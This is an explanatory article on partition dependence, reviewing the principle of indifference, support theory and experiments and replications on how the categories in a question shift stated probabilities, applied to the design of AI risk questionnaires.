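# Partition dependence: how the categories in a question shape stated probabilities, and what this means for AI risk questionnaires

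## What partition dependence is, and why no list of possibilities is neutral

Partition dependence is the tendency of people's stated probabilities to change with the possibilities that a question lists or implies. It can arise wherever people express a judgement as a number, including in questionnaires that ask experts or the public how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Anyone writing such a questionnaire has to choose categories, and that choice can change the answers even though it gives respondents no new evidence.

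Suppose someone who hasn't seen a forecast is asked, "How likely is it that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week?" This brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter and that it won't. If the question is instead "How likely is it that the hottest day next week will be Sunday?", all seven days come to mind. Both questions are about the same event, so a consistent person would give both the same answer. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) used this pair in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* to argue that the first wording draws answers toward 1/2 and the second toward 1/7, and their four studies found biases of this kind.

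A *partition* is a set of possibilities of which exactly one will be true. A question can state its partition or imply it, as the weather questions do. If probability is divided equally among the n possibilities in a partition, each gets 1/n, which is its *ignorance prior*. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives the example of a competition with ten candidates whose abilities are unknown, where each candidate's ignorance prior is 1/10. Even a question about a single event implies a partition. In another of the paper's examples, asking whether the winner will score below 50 suggests two possibilities, below and above. Asking whether the winner will score between 50 and 100 suggests three, because the score could also fall below or above that range, so the ignorance prior drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

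A *two-way question* suggests that something either happens or does not, which researchers call a case partition. A *many-way question* suggests a choice among n possibilities, which they call a class partition. The many-way form often gives an event a lower ignorance prior, but not always, because an event that covers k of the n possibilities has a prior of k/n. For example, the ignorance prior that next week's warmest day will fall between Monday and Friday is 1/2 if the respondent thinks "weekday or weekend" and 5/7 if the respondent thinks of the seven days.

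Most respondents know something about the matter, so they do not simply report the ignorance prior. Their *underlying belief* is the probability they would state if the partition had no influence. Researchers cannot observe this belief directly and have to infer it from answers to differently worded questions. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen conjecture that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little toward what they believe. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* similarly models the stated probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior that treats the possibilities alike. On either account, a person whose underlying belief in a hot Sunday is 30% would tend to state more than 30% when asked the two-way question and less when asked the many-way one.

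Fox and Levav proposed in *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004) that people normally use the simplest partition that fits the problem, and a finer one when the wording brings it to mind. The simplest partition can be the wrong one, as in their example of a department that interviews three candidates, Ames, Boyd and Clark, in arbitrary order and with no favourite beforehand. The department then learns that Ames is stronger than Clark. The probability that Ames is the strongest of the three is now 2/3, because the candidates can rank in six equally likely orders, three of which put Ames above Clark, and Ames comes top in two of those three. Striking out Clark and counting the two remaining names gives the tempting but wrong answer of 1/2. The puzzle has a correct partition because its set-up makes the six orders equally likely, but questions about the future of a technology rarely come with such a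 set-up.

### The principle of insufficient reason

Giving each possibility an equal share of probability is an old rule for how people *ought* to reason. According to Gilboa's *The Principle of Indifference* (2013), writers credit Jacob Bernoulli, and sometimes Laplace, with the rule that each of n possible outcomes should get a probability of 1/n if there is no reason to think one likelier than another. In 1814, Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally uncertain about each (reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, 2002). John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), renamed the "principle of non-sufficient reason" the "principle of indifference". In his version, alternatives are equally probable, relative to what we know, if we know of no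 reason to favour one of them.

The principle of indifference is a norm that applies only when people have no reason to prefer one possibility to another, whereas partition dependence is a habit that also appears when they do have such reasons. Even in cases of ignorance, the principle does not give a single correct answer, as Keynes warned when he set it out, so a questionnaire author cannot use it to find the correct partition.

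Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, retells Keynes's simplest illustration. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book's cover. We have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so we give red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2. The cover can be at most one of these colours, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 1, but they add up to 3/2.

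Applying equal shares only to the finest partition, the one with the most specific outcomes, does not solve the problem. For two tossed coins, it does give the familiar answer. "No heads, one head, two heads" would give 1/3 each, but "one head" covers two distinct outcomes, and counting all four gives 1/4 each. Norton points out that the 1/4 comes from our knowledge that the coins are fair and the tosses independent. If the two coins are instead in a collector's display case, the collector may well have turned one of each side up, which would make "one head" close to certain. Some problems also have no finest partition. The colours of a book cover, for example, form a continuous spectrum, and anyone can divide a band of it again.

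Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example shows the problem for continuous quantities. In the version in Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference*, all we know is that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we spread probability evenly over side length, the probability that the next cube has a side of less than 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, so spreading probability evenly over volume gives 1/8. Face area is an equally good description, and it gives 1/4.

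| Quantity that gets equal shares | Full range | Range for sides under 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

Every row describes the same cubes and the same event. Any evidence we have for an even spread over side length is equally evidence for an even spread over volume, and the two cannot both be right.

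Dividing probability equally can also give contradictory answers when the options are few and separate. Norton's example is a diamond-shaped checkerboard of 13 squares, with rows of one, three, five, three and one squares, and columns of the same sizes. Someone has chosen a square, and we do not know how. If each of the five rows gets 1/5, then the top and bottom squares get 1/5 each, because each is a whole row. Both are in the central column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But if each column gets 1/5, so does the central one. A defender of equal division could divide the probability among the 13 individual squares instead. An AI questionnaire has no comparable basic units, because "catastrophe" divides just as naturally by cause as by decade or by number of deaths.

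The choice of partition can also reverse a decision. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) argues that assigning equal probabilities to states violates a condition it calls state-individuation invariance, which says that splitting one state into two duplicates should not change which option is better. In its example, one option yields 8 units of value in state S1 and 2 in state S2, and a rival option yields 1 and 7. If the two states are equally probable, the first option averages 5 and the rival 4. If S2 is split into two versions that differ in nothing relevant, each of the three states gets a probability of 1/3, and the first option averages 4 and the rival 5.

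### How philosophers have responded

Some philosophers keep the principle but restrict it. If a prize sits behind one of three doors, 1/3 for each door seems right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the cube factory may show only that we should not overstate how widely the principle applies. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to make the restriction precise by requiring the same probabilities in any two problems about which we have the same knowledge. In some problems, but not all, only one assignment meets this requirement. Norton objects to any restriction of the form "use equal shares only when condition X holds" by asking what we should do when we do not know whether X holds, which is usually the case for long-range questions about AI.

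Others give up the principle. The probability theorist Terrence Fine argued in 1973 that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, so a rule that assigns these different probabilities cannot represent ignorance. Some critics conclude that a person in complete ignorance should assign no probability at all. Norton still holds that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them, but rejects the assumption that probabilities can always express this. In Norton's alternative, every uncertain outcome has the same degree of support under complete ignorance, even an outcome that combines two others, so degrees of support do not add up as probabilities must.

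A less drastic option is to allow imprecise probabilities, which are ranges with a lower and an upper limit. *Human Judgment under Sample Space Ignorance* (Smithson, Bartos and Takemura, 1999) describes the statistician Peter Walley's version. Walley requires that the initial limits for an event not depend on the list of possibilities in which it appears. In his model, if an event has occurred n times in N trials, the lower limit is n/(N + s) and the upper limit is (n + s)/(N + s), where s is a positive number that expresses caution. Suppose that two of eight marbles drawn from a bag were red and that s is 1. The probability that the next marble is red then runs from 2/9 to 3/9, or about 22% to 33%, however many colours are in the bag.

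The drawback is that a person with no observations must answer "between 0 and 1". Many people seem willing to do so. When Smithson and colleagues asked 99 students for the limits on the probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of unknown colours, 59 gave exactly that range. But the range is of little use in a questionnaire whose users want a single percentage, and anyone who insists on a single percentage in a state of ignorance has to get it from some partition.

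### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offered a related account of judgement before the work on partitions. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different numbers. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but the longer description generally gets the higher probability. Replacing a category with more specific ones that cover the same ground is known as *unpacking*. The theory assumes that people weigh the evidence, or support, that each description brings to mind. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis H and s(A) the support for its alternative A, the judged probability of H is s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]. Unpacking H tends to raise its support and therefore its probability, and unpacking A lowers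 the probability of H. When there are only two hypotheses, their judged probabilities add up to 1, but when people judge the parts of a hypothesis separately, the total tends to exceed the probability they give the whole. A bias toward equal shares also predicts that unpacking a category raises its probability, but because the category then takes up more places in the partition.

### Two forms of AI risk question

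Questionnaires and written arguments about AI risk often take one of two forms. A *scenario list* is a many-way question in which respondents divide 100% among mutually exclusive scenarios or outcomes. A *premise chain* is a series of two-way (yes/no) questions, each assuming that the earlier answers were yes, and the probabilities of yes are multiplied.

An invented miniature of each can cover the same ground. The scenario list asks respondents to divide 100% among four outcomes by the year 2100:

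- No AI system escapes human control.
- At least one escapes, but none does serious harm.
- An escaped system does serious harm, but none causes a catastrophe.
- An escaped system causes a catastrophe.

The premise chain consists of three questions. Will any AI system escape human control by 2100? If so, will an escaped system do serious harm? If so, will one cause a catastrophe? A respondent who answers 60%, 50% and 20% has given the catastrophe a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%.

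The chain has the same four possible outcomes as the list. Splitting the probability equally among the outcomes on the list gives each one 1/4. Splitting it equally between yes and no at each question in the chain gives "no escape" 1/2 and the catastrophe 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8.

| Outcome by 2100 | Ignorance prior in the scenario list | Ignorance prior implied by the premise chain |
|---|---|---|
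| No escape | 25% | 50% |
| Escape without serious harm | 25% | 25% |
| Serious harm without catastrophe | 25% | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe | 25% | 12.5% |

The single direct question "Will an escaped AI system cause a catastrophe by 2100?" would have an ignorance prior of 50%. Each form of the question would pull answers toward its own ignorance prior if respondents adopt the partition it suggests, but their answers need not match that prior. The strength of this pull can only be inferred from research on other subjects, because no known experiment has randomly given respondents different partitions of the same AI risk question.

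Adding detail also raises the ignorance prior for catastrophe in the list but lowers it in the chain. Splitting the list's catastrophe category into catastrophes that humanity survives and those it does not makes catastrophe two of five categories, which raises its combined ignorance prior from 25% to 40%. Now suppose the chain has an extra question before the last one, asking whether the harm will spread beyond one country, as it would in any catastrophe. Catastrophe then depends on the answers to four yes/no questions instead of three, and its ignorance prior falls from 12.5% to 6.25%.

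## Experiments in which rewording or regrouping a question changed the answer

To test whether a partition changes people's answers, researchers give different groups different versions of the same question and compare their answers. If the versions describe the same event and convey the same information, the groups' average answers should differ only by chance. Some experiments have removed or split categories in a list, and others have changed a few words without changing the event.

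### The car that would not start

*Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into categories. One tree divided the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, faults in the starting system, faults in the ignition system, faults in the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The researchers asked one group of experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimate how many belonged to each branch. A second group worked from a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

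Pruning the diagram does not change what goes wrong with cars, so cases from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". If, to use invented figures, the first group put 35 cases under the three missing branches and 5 under "all other problems", the second group should have put all 40 there. Most of the missing cases did not move there, so the second group gave the remaining branches a larger share than the first group had.

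Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same incomplete transfer and tested three explanations, including that people don't think of the omitted causes. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found it and calls it "pruning bias". A *catch-all category*, an option such as "other scenarios" that covers everything not listed, is therefore a poor substitute for listing the possibilities separately.

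Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. We would expect this if people divide the cases among the main branches, because extra detail beneath a branch does not create another main branch.

Fault-tree experiments cannot isolate the effect of the categories, because a pruned tree has fewer categories and also reminds people of fewer causes. A cleaner test would name the same possibilities in both versions, or leave people to supply them, and vary only how the question divides them.

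### The same event in different words

Fox and Rottenstreich ran tests of this kind for *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, using two-way and many-way questions like the pair about next Sunday's weather. Their participants were undergraduates and business students at US universities. They described their methods briefly, and Ding and Feldman later compiled the sample sizes and results to repeat the tests.

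Study 1a asked 94 people about three events of which most would have known little:

- Sunday having the highest noon temperature of the coming week at O'Hare airport in Chicago
- the University of Illinois winning the scoring title in women's lacrosse in the Big Ten, a college sports conference
- General Motors' share price rising more than that of any other company in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies

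The ignorance prior was 1/2 under the two-way wording. Under the many-way wording, it was 1/7 for the weather, 1/30 for the share price and about 1/10 for the lacrosse. (The Big Ten actually had 11 teams, but the researchers assumed that most people would take its name literally.)

Answers matched the many-way ignorance prior 49% of the time under the many-way wording and 19% of the time under the two-way wording. Answers of 1/2 made up 19% of responses to the two-way wording and 8% of responses to the many-way wording. People who read the two-way wording therefore gave the many-way prior as often as they gave 1/2, so many of them evidently thought of the seven days or the 30 companies on their own. The two-way wording made people less likely to count the other days or companies, but it did not confine them to two possibilities.

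These results could also mean that many-way wording makes any event sound less likely. In Study 1b, the researchers tested this by asking 42 people for the probability that the warmest day of the next week would fall on a weekday. The ignorance prior for this event is 1/2 under the two-way wording and 5/7, or 71%, under the many-way wording. This time the many-way wording produced higher answers, with a mean of 72% against 61%. Under the many-way wording, 55% of people answered 5/7, compared with 23% under the two-way wording. So the wording pulls answers toward its own ignorance prior, whether that is higher or lower. However, the medians were almost the same, at 71% and 69%, which suggests that the difference in means came mainly from a minority who gave much lower answers to the two-way question.

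People usually know something about the subject of a question, and Studies 2 and 3 examined such cases. In Study 2, students estimated where their own score would fall within a group whose other members they knew. Ding and Feldman left this study out of their replication because the original paper gives almost no information about its method or results. The 73 people in Study 3 were told that a company planned to offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, then read part of a letter recommending one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability that K.T. would receive an offer was 40% under the two-way wording and 23% under the many-way wording. Only 6% of the two-way group answered exactly 10%, compared with 28% of the many-way group.

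The 10% in this study is the proportion of applicants who will get a job, so a sensible respondent should start from it and then adjust for the letter. Both groups had this figure, so the gap between their answers is still an effect of wording, but the many-way question may have helped people by directing them to a relevant fact. The same is true of the Sunday question, where 1/7 is a more reasonable starting point than 1/2. Ding and Feldman found that wording affected the number of many-way answers more consistently than the number of answers near 1/2, and suggested that the many-way answers may fit standard probability theory better. A list of AI scenarios has no such advantage, because nobody has a population of past cases in which each scenario came true equally often.

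Study 4 replaced the numerical question with a choice. Participants could have $10 for certain or take a bet that paid $50, and the researchers paid some of them, selected at random, according to what they chose. In the two-way wording, the bet paid if General Motors' share price rose by a greater percentage that day than any other in the Dow Jones. In the many-way wording, it paid if the share with the greatest percentage rise was General Motors. Someone who cares only about the average payment should take the bet if they think the probability of winning is above 20%. At a probability of 1/2 the bet is worth $25 on average, and at 1/30 it is worth $1.67. Of the 74 people who saw the two-way wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% of the 70 who saw the many-way wording. This is the weakest of the original results. It was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only because the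 researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone, and it would have narrowly missed that level on a two-tailed test.

### Counting the cases that remain

Some questions, including every question after the first in a premise chain, ask for a probability assuming that something else is true. Fox and Levav studied how people answer such questions when the possibilities look interchangeable. They propose that people divide the possibilities into equally likely cases, strike out those that the new information excludes, and count the rest. This often works, but it gives wrong answers if people start from too coarse a partition or if the remaining cases are no longer equally likely.

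Their first experiment was a card game with 104 visitors to a student centre at Duke University. The experimenter shuffled five cards, including one ace, and dealt two to the participant and three to himself. A participant who ended up with the ace won $1. The experimenter looked at his own hand and turned up none, one or two cards that were not the ace, depending on the group. Participants then stated the probability that the ace was among his face-down cards and decided whether to swap hands.

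The correct answer is 3/5 in every group. The experimenter always has at least two cards that are not the ace, and he looks before choosing which to show, so turning up those cards reveals nothing about who holds the ace. But a participant who strikes out the exposed cards and counts the rest will answer 2/4 after one card and 1/3 after two. The median answers matched this method exactly, at 60% with no cards exposed, 50% with one and 33% with two. The proportion who agreed to swap fell from 58% to 23% and then to 15%, although swapping was always the better choice.

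A follow-up with 126 people compared turning two cards face up with only pointing at them and saying that neither was the ace. Both give the same information, but pointing leaves all five cards face down. With pointing, the share of people who gave the wrong answer of 1/3 fell from 66% to 48%, and the share who answered correctly rose from 8% to 26%. Whether the two cards were face up or face down therefore affected which possibilities people counted.

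Fox and Levav next reworded three well-known puzzles for business students, most of them recruited from courses on probability or decision models. All the students had recently had training in probability. Each received a wording that suggested either a coarse partition or the finer one needed for the correct answer.

The first puzzle has the same structure as the one about the three job candidates. Three companies have developed cancer drugs, A, B and C, and a laboratory has established that A is more effective than C. In one version, the regulator would reveal the most effective drug, and participants gave the probability that it would be A. In the other, the regulator would rank all three drugs, and participants gave the probability that A would come ahead of both B and C. The ranking version brings to mind the six possible orders, which makes it easier to reach the correct answer of 2/3.

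In the second puzzle, Mr Smith has two children. In one version, people are told that at least one is a boy and asked for the probability that "the other child" is a boy. This wording directs attention to a single child, who may be a boy or a girl. In the other version, people are told that the children are not both girls and asked for the probability that both are boys. This wording suggests four combinations by order of birth, and removing girl–girl leaves three, one of which is boy–boy.

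In the third puzzle, a hat holds three cards: one red on both sides, one white on both sides, and one red on one side and white on the other. You draw a card and see a red side. What is the probability that the hidden side is also red? The answer is 2/3, because two of the three red sides you could be looking at belong to the all-red card. People tend to rule out the all-white card, count the remaining two and answer 1/2. The alternative version numbered the sides to make people think of six sides instead of three cards.

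| Puzzle | Students | Correct answer | Gave the correct answer: coarse / fine wording | Answered 1/2: coarse / fine wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 129 | 2/3 | 10% / 23% | 64% / 53% |
| Mr Smith's children | 122 | 1/3 | 3% / 31% | 85% / 39% |
| Three cards | 76 | 2/3 | 3% / 27% | 59% / 24% |

Wording had a large effect in the problems about children and cards. In the drug problem, the effect was in the predicted direction but just missed the 5% significance threshold. The finer wording also produced new mistakes. In the card problem, 35% of those who received it answered 1/3, compared with 13% of those who received the usual version, apparently because they counted two sides out of six and forgot to exclude the white ones. Suggesting a finer partition therefore helps only people who also use the information they are given.

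The students' written explanations are more direct evidence of how they reasoned. About 60% described dividing up the possibilities. Of these, 70% gave the answer that follows from their own partition once the excluded cases are removed, and another 22% gave the answer that follows if no cases are removed. None of the students who explained their answer with a formal calculation got it right.

These puzzles are an extreme case, because people have nothing to go on except the number of possibilities. Fox and Levav's last experiment extended the account to situations in which people can tell the possibilities apart, where Fox and Levav expect people to combine counting with other ways of judging. The effect sizes in the table are therefore a poor guide to surveys of people who have opinions about the subject. The puzzles are relevant to surveys because training in probability did not prevent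 the mistake, and because a condition can lead people to redistribute probability by counting when it should not.

### A larger replication

The original wording studies had between 42 and 144 participants each, and small studies that reach publication tend to overstate effects. In 2024, Ding and Feldman repeated Studies 1a, 1b, 3 and 4 with 603 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Their replication was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection began.

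Random assignment gave 300 people the two-way wording and 303 the many-way wording. Each person answered the questions from all four studies in random order. Some details had to change from the original. The University of Michigan replaced Illinois, which no longer competed in the lacrosse league, and participants were told that the league had seven teams. IBM replaced General Motors, which had left the Dow Jones. Participants had to answer in percentages, whereas the original had also allowed fractions, and everyone received the same fee whatever they chose in the betting question.

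The table gives the mean answers. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive *d* means the difference was in the predicted direction. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Event | Ignorance prior: two-way / many-way | Mean answer: two-way / many-way | Cohen's d in the replication | Cohen's d in the original |
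|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is hottest (1a) | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.41) | 0.55 |
| Michigan wins lacrosse title (1a) | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IBM shares rise most (1a) | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.24) | 0.55 |
| Warmest day is a weekday (1b) | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0.87 |
| K.T. gets a job offer (3) | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.47 |

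The original figures are approximate because Ding and Feldman had to work most of them out from limited published statistics. The figure for Study 1a covers all three of its questions.

The weekday, job-offer and Sunday questions all replicated clearly, although the Sunday effect was less than half its original size. For the lacrosse question, the researchers' main test, which compares the ranks of the answers, showed a difference, but a comparison of the means did not. Neither test showed a difference for the IBM question.

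Ding and Feldman also counted the answers that fell within five percentage points of each ignorance prior. The many-way wording increased the share of answers near the many-way prior in four of the five questions:

| Event | Answers near the many-way prior: two-way / many-way wording | Answers near 1/2: two-way / many-way wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is hottest | 34% / 48% | 19% / 11% |
| Michigan wins lacrosse title | 41% / 50% | 11% / 9% |
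| IBM shares rise most | 41% / 41% | 10% / 8% |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 23% / 41% | 20% / 9% |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 16% / 30% | 5% / 8% |

The two-way wording reliably increased the number of answers near 1/2 only in the two weather questions. This agrees with the original Study 1a, in which people who read the two-way wording gave the many-way prior as often as they gave 1/2.

Answers to the job-offer question were much higher than in 2003, with medians of 70% and 50% for the two wordings, compared with 40% and 23% in the original. But the gap between the wordings was similar, at 20 points against 17. The new participants were older on average and more varied than the original students, and they apparently took a more favourable view of K.T.'s prospects.

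### The questions that did not replicate

Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgements may be less open to partition dependence than everyday ones, because both of the failures concerned share prices. But there were only two such questions, both about the same event, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was the financial subject or something peculiar to that event. A simpler possibility is that people saw without prompting that one company among 30 has a small chance of coming first. In each group, 41% gave the event a probability of 8% or less.

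The order of the questions may also have mattered. Among people who answered the IBM question first, the mean was 21.9% under the two-way wording and 13.9% under the many-way wording. Among the rest, there was almost no difference. The difference in the first group met the researchers' stricter significance threshold for this analysis on only one of two tests. They concluded that order probably had very little influence, if any, partly because the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, and the original participants had not answered all the other questions beforehand. If earlier questions weaken the effect, experiments that ask each person many questions will underestimate it.

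Study 4 more clearly failed to replicate. In the replication, 21% of people chose the bet under the two-way wording and 24% under the many-way wording, a small difference that was opposite to the predicted direction and could easily be due to chance. The replication paid nobody according to their choice, so its incentives differed from the original's. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), which recommends accepting the replication, is published with reviewers' comments. One reviewer suggested that the results point to a difference between asking people for probabilities and inferring them from choices. The original result was also borderline, so the evidence that these wordings change decisions is much weaker than the evidence that they change stated probabilities.

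### Asking whether the event will not happen

Ding and Feldman added to the original design by asking everyone for the probability that each event would happen and then for the probability that it would not. A consistent person's two answers add up to 100%. The average totals were between about 97% and 102% in nine of the ten combinations of question and wording. The exception was the IBM question in its many-way form, where the averages were 18.0% for happening and 75.5% for not happening, a total of 93.5%. They could not explain why this question was different.

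The answers about events not happening also showed partition dependence. The mean probability that K.T. would *not* get an offer was 41.0% under the two-way wording and 50.5% under the many-way wording. The same four questions showed an effect on the researchers' main test, and the IBM question again showed none. The "not happen" question always came directly after its counterpart, so people could answer it by subtracting their previous answer from 100, and these results are therefore not independent confirmation.

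Within each wording, the answers about K.T. added up to roughly 100%, yet the averages for the two wordings differed by 12 points. Checking that a respondent's probabilities add up to 100% therefore cannot show whether the partition influenced them.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

Ding and Feldman call their replication of *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* "mostly successful". The replication database run by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists it as the paper's only replication and records the outcome as mixed. Both descriptions are defensible. Ding and Feldman had decided in advance to count the replication as successful if at least three of the four studies gave a result in the original direction, and three did. But they had not specified how to score Study 1a, which had three questions, and they decided that two out of three would be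 enough only after seeing the data.

They also made 11 comparisons between their effect sizes and the original ones. They class one result as consistent with the original, seven as smaller but in the same direction, and three as showing no effect. However, one of the seven, the mean answer to the lacrosse question, has a confidence interval that includes zero, so by their own rule it should count as showing no effect. That leaves seven of the 11 comparisons with a detectable effect, six of them smaller than in 2003.

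Related research supports the general finding more strongly than a single replication could. People underused the catch-all branch in fault trees, and they counted the wrong cases in Fox and Levav's puzzles. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper limit instead of one number, and these limits also depended on the partition. Studies of how grouping affects choices are less consistent. In one experiment, people taking sweets from several bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls, so the grouping of the sweets affected what they took. According to Ding and Feldman, one team found no such effect when it repeated the experiment with children and adults, while Li and Feldman replicated the original paper's findings.

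It seems that rewording a question can shift stated probabilities, but usually by much less than the distance between the two ignorance priors. In the replication, the priors for the Sunday question were 36 points apart, and the mean answers were 5 points apart. For the job offer the gaps were 40 and 12 points, and for the weekday question 21 and 10. The effect ranged from about a seventh of the distance to almost half of it on these three questions, and was even smaller and uncertain for lacrosse and IBM, so no single correction factor would fit all five.

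A shift of a few percentage points can still be large relative to a low probability. The median answer to the Sunday question was 15% under the many-way wording and about 24% under the two-way wording, more than one and a half times as high. If answers to an AI risk question shifted by a similar proportion, someone comparing two surveys could mistake a difference in wording for a substantial difference of opinion. But the people in these experiments were mostly judging unfamiliar events for little or no reward, and respondents who know a subject well may be less swayed by wording because their beliefs are firmer.

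## How knowledge, expertise and money at stake change the effect

People who know a lot about a subject still show partition dependence, though less than people who know little. Specialists in probability and traders with money at stake show it too. This matters for AI risk questionnaires because their organisers often look for respondents with special knowledge, such as AI researchers or forecasters with good records on other subjects.

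### Business students and professional decision analysts

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options, often ask specialists how likely various events are, and must decide which events to ask about. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, by Fox and Clemen, reports five studies of whether this decision affects the answers. A chapter by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb in Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005) gives figures from an earlier manuscript of the research.

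The first study found partition dependence for discrete events (separate possibilities, such as the winner of a contest), and the second found it for continuous variables (quantities that an analyst has to divide into ranges).

One test with discrete events used *Business Week*'s ranking of business schools. People judged the probability that a school other than Wharton would be the next to come top. One version spelled this out as Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school other than Wharton. The longer description did not raise the probability people gave, although support theory predicts that it would. The total did rise when people judged each of the five possibilities separately, on its own branch. If Wharton is the only other branch, the separate branches raise the ignorance prior for "not Wharton" from 1/2 to 5/6.

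Harvard and Stanford are obvious candidates, and reminding people of them did not change the stated probability. It rose only when each school had its own place for an answer. This suggests that overlooking possibilities is not the only cause of partition dependence, so experts in a survey may show it even when they know all the possibilities.

Studies 3 and 4 tested whether knowledge of the subject reduces the bias, and both found that it does. In one test of this kind, MBA students predicted where two share indexes would close at the end of the year. The students were taking a course on decision models and had already had training in probability theory. One index was the NASDAQ, which covers American shares, and the other was the Jakarta index, which covers Indonesian ones. Fox and Clemen used two sets of ranges:

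- below 1,000; 1,000 to 2,000; 2,001 to 4,000; above 4,000
- 4,000 or below; 4,001 to 8,000; 8,001 to 16,000; above 16,000

Each student used one set of ranges for the NASDAQ and the other for the Jakarta index. Whether the last digit of the student's telephone number was odd or even determined which set went with which index. The students could see that the ranges were assigned this way, which rules out a reasonable excuse for partition dependence, that respondents often take the ranges in a question as a hint about where the answer lies.

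A value of 4,000 or below covers three of the four ranges in the first set and one in the second, so its ignorance prior is 75% with the first set and 25% with the second. For the Jakarta index, the median answers were also 75% and 25%. The median student rated their knowledge of this index at 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, and apparently relied only on the number of ranges. For the NASDAQ, where the median rating was 7, the median answers were 50% and 25%. This gap was half as large as the one for the Jakarta index, but the median answer was still twice as high when the same event covered three ranges instead of one.

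In Study 5, Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how many people would belong to it in five years. The members are academics and practitioners who study how to make decisions under uncertainty. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 and one for "more than 1,000". The other half saw one range for "1,000 or less" and four above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

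The table compares the three results. The last column gives the gap between the two median answers as a percentage of the gap between the two ignorance priors. It would be 0% if the ranges had no influence and 100% if people gave every range the same probability.

| Event | Respondents | Ignorance priors | Median answers | Gap in answers as a share of gap in priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | MBA students | 25% / 75% | 25% / 75% | 100% |
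| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | MBA students | 25% / 75% | 25% / 50% | 50% |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | Decision analysts | 20% / 80% | 12% / 27% | 25% |

The decision analysts had the smallest bias by this measure, but they also answered a different question, so the table does not show how much of the difference came from their training. They had two advantages few respondents to an AI questionnaire would have, because assessing probabilities was part of their field and the question was about their own society. Even so, the median for one group of analysts was more than twice the median for the other.

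### Teaching people the frequencies

Share indexes differ in many ways besides how well students know them. See, Fox and Rottenstreich had more control over what participants knew because they taught it to them. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, participants watched grey or black triangles, circles, squares and diamonds flash on a computer screen, then estimated how often the various shapes and colours had appeared.

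The estimates were a compromise between the frequencies people had seen and the ignorance priors, which were 1/4 for a shape and 1/2 for a colour. Suppose that 40% of the objects were triangles and 40% were black. A participant would tend to estimate less than 40% for triangles and more than 40% for black objects. The researchers set the frequencies themselves, so they could compare each estimate with a correct answer, which nobody can do with a prediction about the distant future.

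Some participants had a better opportunity to learn, with more repetitions and more time to look at each object. Their estimates showed significantly less partition dependence, but the bias did not disappear.

The published version of the research, *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), also examined confidence. Participants who were more confident in what they had learned generally showed less bias. But when the question made the ignorance prior especially noticeable, the bias was strong whether people were confident or not. The prior needed to be noticeable when people gave their estimates, but it didn't need to be noticeable while they watched the objects.

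This last finding suggests that the bias can arise when people turn their knowledge into a number, however they acquired that knowledge. Someone who has studied a subject for years without dividing it into five categories could still drift toward 20% for each when a form lists five. A scenario list shows all its categories at once, so it may be the kind of question where confidence reduces the bias least.

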